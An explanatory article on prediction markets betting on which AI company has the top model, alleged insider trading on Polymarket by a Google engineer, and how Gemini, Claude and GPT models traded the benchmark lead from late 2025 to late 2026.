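Google won Polymarket's November 2025 market, but its contract accounted for only $833,000 of the $7.5 million volume. The busiest contract by far, at $2.7 million, was on Mistral, a French company that was never a serious contender for first place. In October, a contract on Microsoft, another long shot, had drawn $1.1 million, according to Accrue.

A long shot can attract heavy trading even if few people expect it to win, because every trade also includes a bet against it. Someone who bets against Mistral at 99.9 cents collects a dollar at the end of the month with very little risk. Large traders may have used such contracts almost like a savings account, though the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

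In November 2024, Kalshi opened its market on the best model of 2025, and traders expected OpenAI to win. Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, and then fell behind Gemini, according to Kubinec (2025), in *Prediction markets*. By 28 August, Gemini stood at 58%, ChatGPT at 19% and Grok at 17%. Polymarket's traders gave Google a slightly higher chance, 66%.

At that point Gemini 2.5 Pro was only slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the leaderboard, and PYMNTS quotes a Kalshi user who couldn't see why the odds were so far apart. Traders may have been betting on the next Gemini as well as the current one. After Google released Gemini 3, the odds rose above 91%. Kalshi's December contract settled on the favourite, Gemini 3 Pro, and Polymarket's settled on Google. A Gemini share bought for 58 cents in August would have returned a dollar.

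Forecasts for the following year did worse. In late December 2025, Kubinec reported, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both months, and in fact every month from February to September. Google won again in October. These are some of the results that DeFi Rate lists:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume |
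|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google | $7.5 million |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million |
| January 2026 | Google | $29.0 million |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million |

Two misses are not enough to show whether the traders were somewhat overconfident or just unlucky. If the odds were right and the two results were independent, the chance of both forecasts failing would be 0.26 × 0.35, or about 9%. But the results were linked, because a company that has lost the lead by March is less likely to hold it in June. That raises the chance of a double miss, to 26% at most.

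Kubinec also doubted the markets because Polymarket gave OpenAI a 29% chance and Anthropic a 36% chance of being acquired within a year, which seemed implausible given their enormous valuations. Another reason was that both exchanges advertised heavily to people with no special knowledge of the industry. Both points weaken a Kalshi spokesperson's claim to PYMNTS in August that its markets were "extremely efficient" and a "source of truth".

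On 24 November 2026, six days before the check, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning that month's market. Its Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with a score of 1539, and two other Gemini 4 models came next, so Google could still have won if Carbon had lost its lead. Interest had fallen a long way by then, and the November markets on Polymarket and Kalshi had drawn about $1.95 million combined.

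### Inside information

Hundreds of employees may know a launch date in advance, which makes it unusually easy to bet on unfairly. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. Their winnings added to suspicions that some traders worked at OpenAI or Google, but nobody showed that these four did. Kubinec was sceptical, asking why anyone would risk a job at one of the world's most valuable companies for a few thousand dollars.

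Some enthusiasts think insiders should be welcome. Gizmodo quotes one who argued that people bet on a release to learn when it will happen, and that an insider's trade gives them that information. Such a trade does make the price more accurate, but the insider's profit comes from the other traders, who will stop taking part if they expect to lose to people with better information. An employee with money on a date might also try to influence the launch. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to ban trading by anyone who may hold confidential information or could affect the result.

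The first criminal case against a Google employee over such bets concerned search trends, not AI models. On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who lives in Switzerland (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, filed a civil complaint the same day.

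Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo used confidential data from Year in Search, Google's annual list of trending searches, to bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. According to their complaint, he opened the data on 15 October 2025 and started betting the next day. On 27 November the data allegedly showed that the singer d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the top trending person. About three hours later, he allegedly bet on d4vd at odds close to zero, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* (2026). In all, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

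Edelstein (2026) reports in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* that much of the money was bet against particular outcomes, including $937,688 against the model Bianca Censori coming first. Investigators say they traced cryptocurrency from a linked wallet to a payment account that Spagnuolo had opened with an Italian identity card. Google put the engineer on leave and said that using confidential information to bet was a serious breach of its policies.

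Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's analysis of both complaints, describes only Year in Search trades and none on Gemini. It also identifies weak points in the case. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that the data had commercial value to Google as a secret. An appeals court in New York threw out a similar conviction in 2025 because the information was not central to the company's business. Commodities fraud doesn't require this, but the bets must count as swaps, a kind of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. Sidley thinks that may be hard to establish because the search rankings seem to affect mainly Google's own revenue, not wider markets.

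On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, which remain unproven. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, that the United States has no authority over a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting a Wired report, says the motion did not outright deny that Spagnuolo had made money from internal information.

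What counts as a swap also matters for bets on AI releases. Prosecutors might find a case about a model's launch date easier to argue, since a major launch can affect the share prices of Google's parent company and its rivals. The exchanges have started to act before a ruling. Sidley reported in June that one leading platform would start requiring some users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading.

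## How rivals responded and how long the lead lasted

Gemini 3 Pro's lead lasted longer on some measures than on others. Anthropic took a clear lead in coding within six days, and OpenAI passed Google on several reasoning tests in December 2025. On Arena's text ranking, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first until February 2026.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and called it "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use" in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The model fixed 80.9% of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of about 24 faults. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic's chart exaggerated the lead because its vertical axis didn't start at zero.

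Opus 4.5 also led on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, with 59.3% to Gemini 3 Pro's 54.2%, but part of that gap came from the test conditions. Google reported the 54.2% figure, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.7% when Anthropic ran the test on more reliable servers. Opus 4.5 reached 59.3% only with twice the usual allowance of reasoning tokens, and scored 57.8% with the usual allowance, according to Anthropic's system card. The lead of 57.8% over 56.7% is about one point, roughly the margin of error.

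Independent tests partly supported Anthropic's claim about coding. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 had the best score of any model on Artificial Analysis's harder command-line test. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, though, it scored 70, level with GPT-5.1 and three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Google's model also kept a lead of about five points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

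Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. That was still more than twice what Google charged.

### The "code red" memo and GPT-5.2

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned staff in November that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds". He expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman's 'Code Red' Response to OpenAI Competitors' Gains*.

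On Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a second memo and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Staff were to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and easier to personalise, and to widen the range of questions it could answer. To free people for this, Altman delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).

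OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said on 18 December that the company had declared code reds before and does so when it wants a "focusing effort" on a single subject, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Chen had an obvious interest in playing the episode down, and by then OpenAI had released a stronger model. Still, the memo fits his account fairly well, since it postponed projects instead of cancelling them and moved people to a single product. The delay to advertising does suggest real concern, because OpenAI was losing a great deal of money and needed new income.

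Altman also promised a reasoning model for the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI must therefore have largely finished GPT-5.2 before the code red, so the model's release on 11 December is not evidence that the alert worked. The table puts the results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) beside the figures that Anthropic published for the other two models:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
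|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 37.6% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 87.0% | 92.4% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 91.8% | 90.8% | 89.6% |

GPT-5.2's big advantage was on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini 3 Pro still had the best score of the three at 37.5%, ahead of the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro at 36.6% and GPT-5.2 at 34.5%. OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning setting and warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different results.

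OpenAI gave more prominence to GDPval, its own test of office work, in which expert judges compare a model's output with a professional's. GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of the comparisons outright and won or tied 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

### Two leaders in January 2026

Gemini 3 Pro was still first on Arena's text ranking on 16 January, according to *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a list compiled by the Japanese bank MUFG. Grok 4.1 Thinking was second, Opus 4.5 was fourth, and GPT-5.2 was not in the top ten. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* gives Gemini 3 Pro 1489 points and Opus 4.5 Thinking 1468, a gap that implies Gemini 3 Pro would win about 53% of the votes between them.

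Artificial Analysis had a different leader that month, GPT-5.2, which scored 51 on version 4.0 of its index. Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the company had dropped three tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and coding because the best models had nearly mastered them. It replaced them with AA-Omniscience; CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems; and GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams.

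The new tests explain part of Google's fall. Gemini 3 Pro led Opus 4.5 by three points on the old index but trailed it by one on the new index, though neither model had changed. GDPval-AA probably made much of the difference. GPT-5.2 scored 1428 on it, Opus 4.5 scored 1399, and GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, came third with 1185, so Gemini 3 Pro must have scored lower. Bias against Google's model is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro was also the judge that compared the answers. It did well on the other two new tests, coming first on AA-Omniscience and second on CritPt.

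Arena's users rated GPT-5.2 much lower. By 8 April, MUFG listed GPT-5.2 High 40th, below the older GPT-5.1 High at 24th, while the version made for everyday use in ChatGPT was eighth. The low rank probably reflected how the model wrote its answers more than how well it could reason.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Arena added it to the text ranking the next day, and by 7 February it was first, as Ríos (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6, leader of the leaderboards*. This ended Google's lead after about eleven weeks. Gemini 3 Pro was fourth on MUFG's February list, behind two versions of Opus 4.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20. It kept first place longer in Arena's separate ranking for prompts with images, where Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* still listed it first in March.

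Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and regained first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 57, against 53 for Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. Running the index cost $892 with Google's model and well over $2,000 with either rival, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came third on Arena's text ranking. AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* lists it at 1493, nine points behind Opus 4.6 Thinking, and Codesota's *AI Text Arena* puts the margin of error on the Opus score at six points. By the end of February, Google led on the index but not with Arena's voters, the reverse of its position in January.

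Office work remained a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40% on GDPval-AA, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's cheaper line, scored 57%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also better at AI research than Gemini 3 Pro. It averaged 1.27 times the human baseline on a set of engineering tasks, up from 1.04, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind again concluded that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level.

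Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, about four months after its release. The model was still fifth on Arena's text ranking in April, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better for the same price, so developers had little reason to stay with the older one.

### Had Google overtaken OpenAI for good?

In November 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that after three years of daily ChatGPT use and two hours with Gemini 3, "I'm not going back". Gemini's audience had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released.

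ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users to Gemini's 650 million monthly users. The gap in monthly users was probably wider, because a monthly count for ChatGPT would also include people who used it less than once a week.

Google soon lost its technical lead over OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro on many tests within about three weeks. After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. When it released Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as "back" among the top three laboratories. Argon scored 53, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was down to 30.

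Most of the fall from 57 to 30 probably reflects harder tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index earlier that month, removing a science test that models had mastered and adding longer, more realistic office tasks. Google's best large model had fallen 23 points behind Astra, which is a fairer comparison because both scores come from the same version of the index.

### Chips, data and products

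A more cautious argument was that Google had lasting advantages even if no single model stayed ahead for long. It trained Gemini on its own chips, which The Daily Upside described as cheaper and less power-hungry than Nvidia's, though less versatile. It could also put Gemini into products that people already used. OpenAI, by contrast, had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing through 2033. It expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, and analysts at the bank HSBC thought it would need another $207 billion by 2030.

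Investors seemed to take the point about chips seriously. In the two weeks or so after the launch, shares in Broadcom, which helps develop Google's chips, rose 11.5%, while Nvidia's fell 1.2%. But share prices move for many reasons, and Nvidia's fall was too small to be much evidence.

The low price of running Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the argument better, but it may not reflect low costs, since a rich company can sell at a loss to win customers. By September the price advantage had gone as well. Argon cost $3.98 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, or $1.99 with a temporary 50% discount, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon used more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra, which could easily cancel out the benefit of cheaper chips.

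OpenAI's models are also evidence that a company doesn't need its own chips to compete. OpenAI says Nvidia processors in Microsoft's data centres supported its large-scale training, and GPT-5.2 still caught up within weeks. Google's advantages probably make it easier to keep competing and to reach users, but they didn't keep its models ahead in 2026.

### Was pre-training still working?

Pre-training is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of data. Researchers had found that its predictions improved at a regular rate as they added parameters, data and computation. By 2025 many people in the industry suspected that this approach had stopped producing much improvement and that further progress would have to come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning.

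Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, used the launch to argue against that view. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Vinyals credited Gemini 3 to better pre-training and post-training. Vinyals wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Members of the Gemini team made a similar case at the NeurIPS research conference, according to notes posted by an attendee, gdymind. They said they were using only part of the video data available, so they were not short of training data.

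Outsiders could check very little of this. Like Artificial Analysis, Kellogg took the model's factual recall as a sign that it was "indeed a much larger model". The investor Tunguz, in *Gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, stated that it had the same one trillion parameters as Gemini 2.5. These claims conflict, and Google has not published the size of either model. If Tunguz is right, the improvement came from something other than size, such as more data or better methods, so it isn't evidence that larger models keep getting better.

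Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that Google kept the same pre-trained model and improved the later training. If so, later training alone raised the score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31.1% to 77.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's own jump on those puzzles is weak evidence about pre-training.

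Factual recall is better evidence, because models learn most of their facts in pre-training, and Gemini 3 Pro set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Vinyals was in a position to know and was probably right that pre-training had helped, but only Google could measure how much.

### The order in late 2026

Google again led Arena's user-voted text ranking in November 2026. In the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon took the first three places with 1527, 1520 and 1513 points, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, the same score as Opus 4.6, by then nine months old. IT之家 also reported that Anthropic had held five of the top eight places a week earlier and OpenAI had held none.

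Google also led the Artificial Analysis index at the start of the month. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in late October with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) gives its score in the first week of November as 60, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, where Opus 5.5 scored 62 in October. Carbon's 59 was much better than Google's usual results in this area.

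Souissi observed that OpenAI's models were still doing better on standard tests than in users' votes. On 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found Astra bad at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement that was "still overrated".
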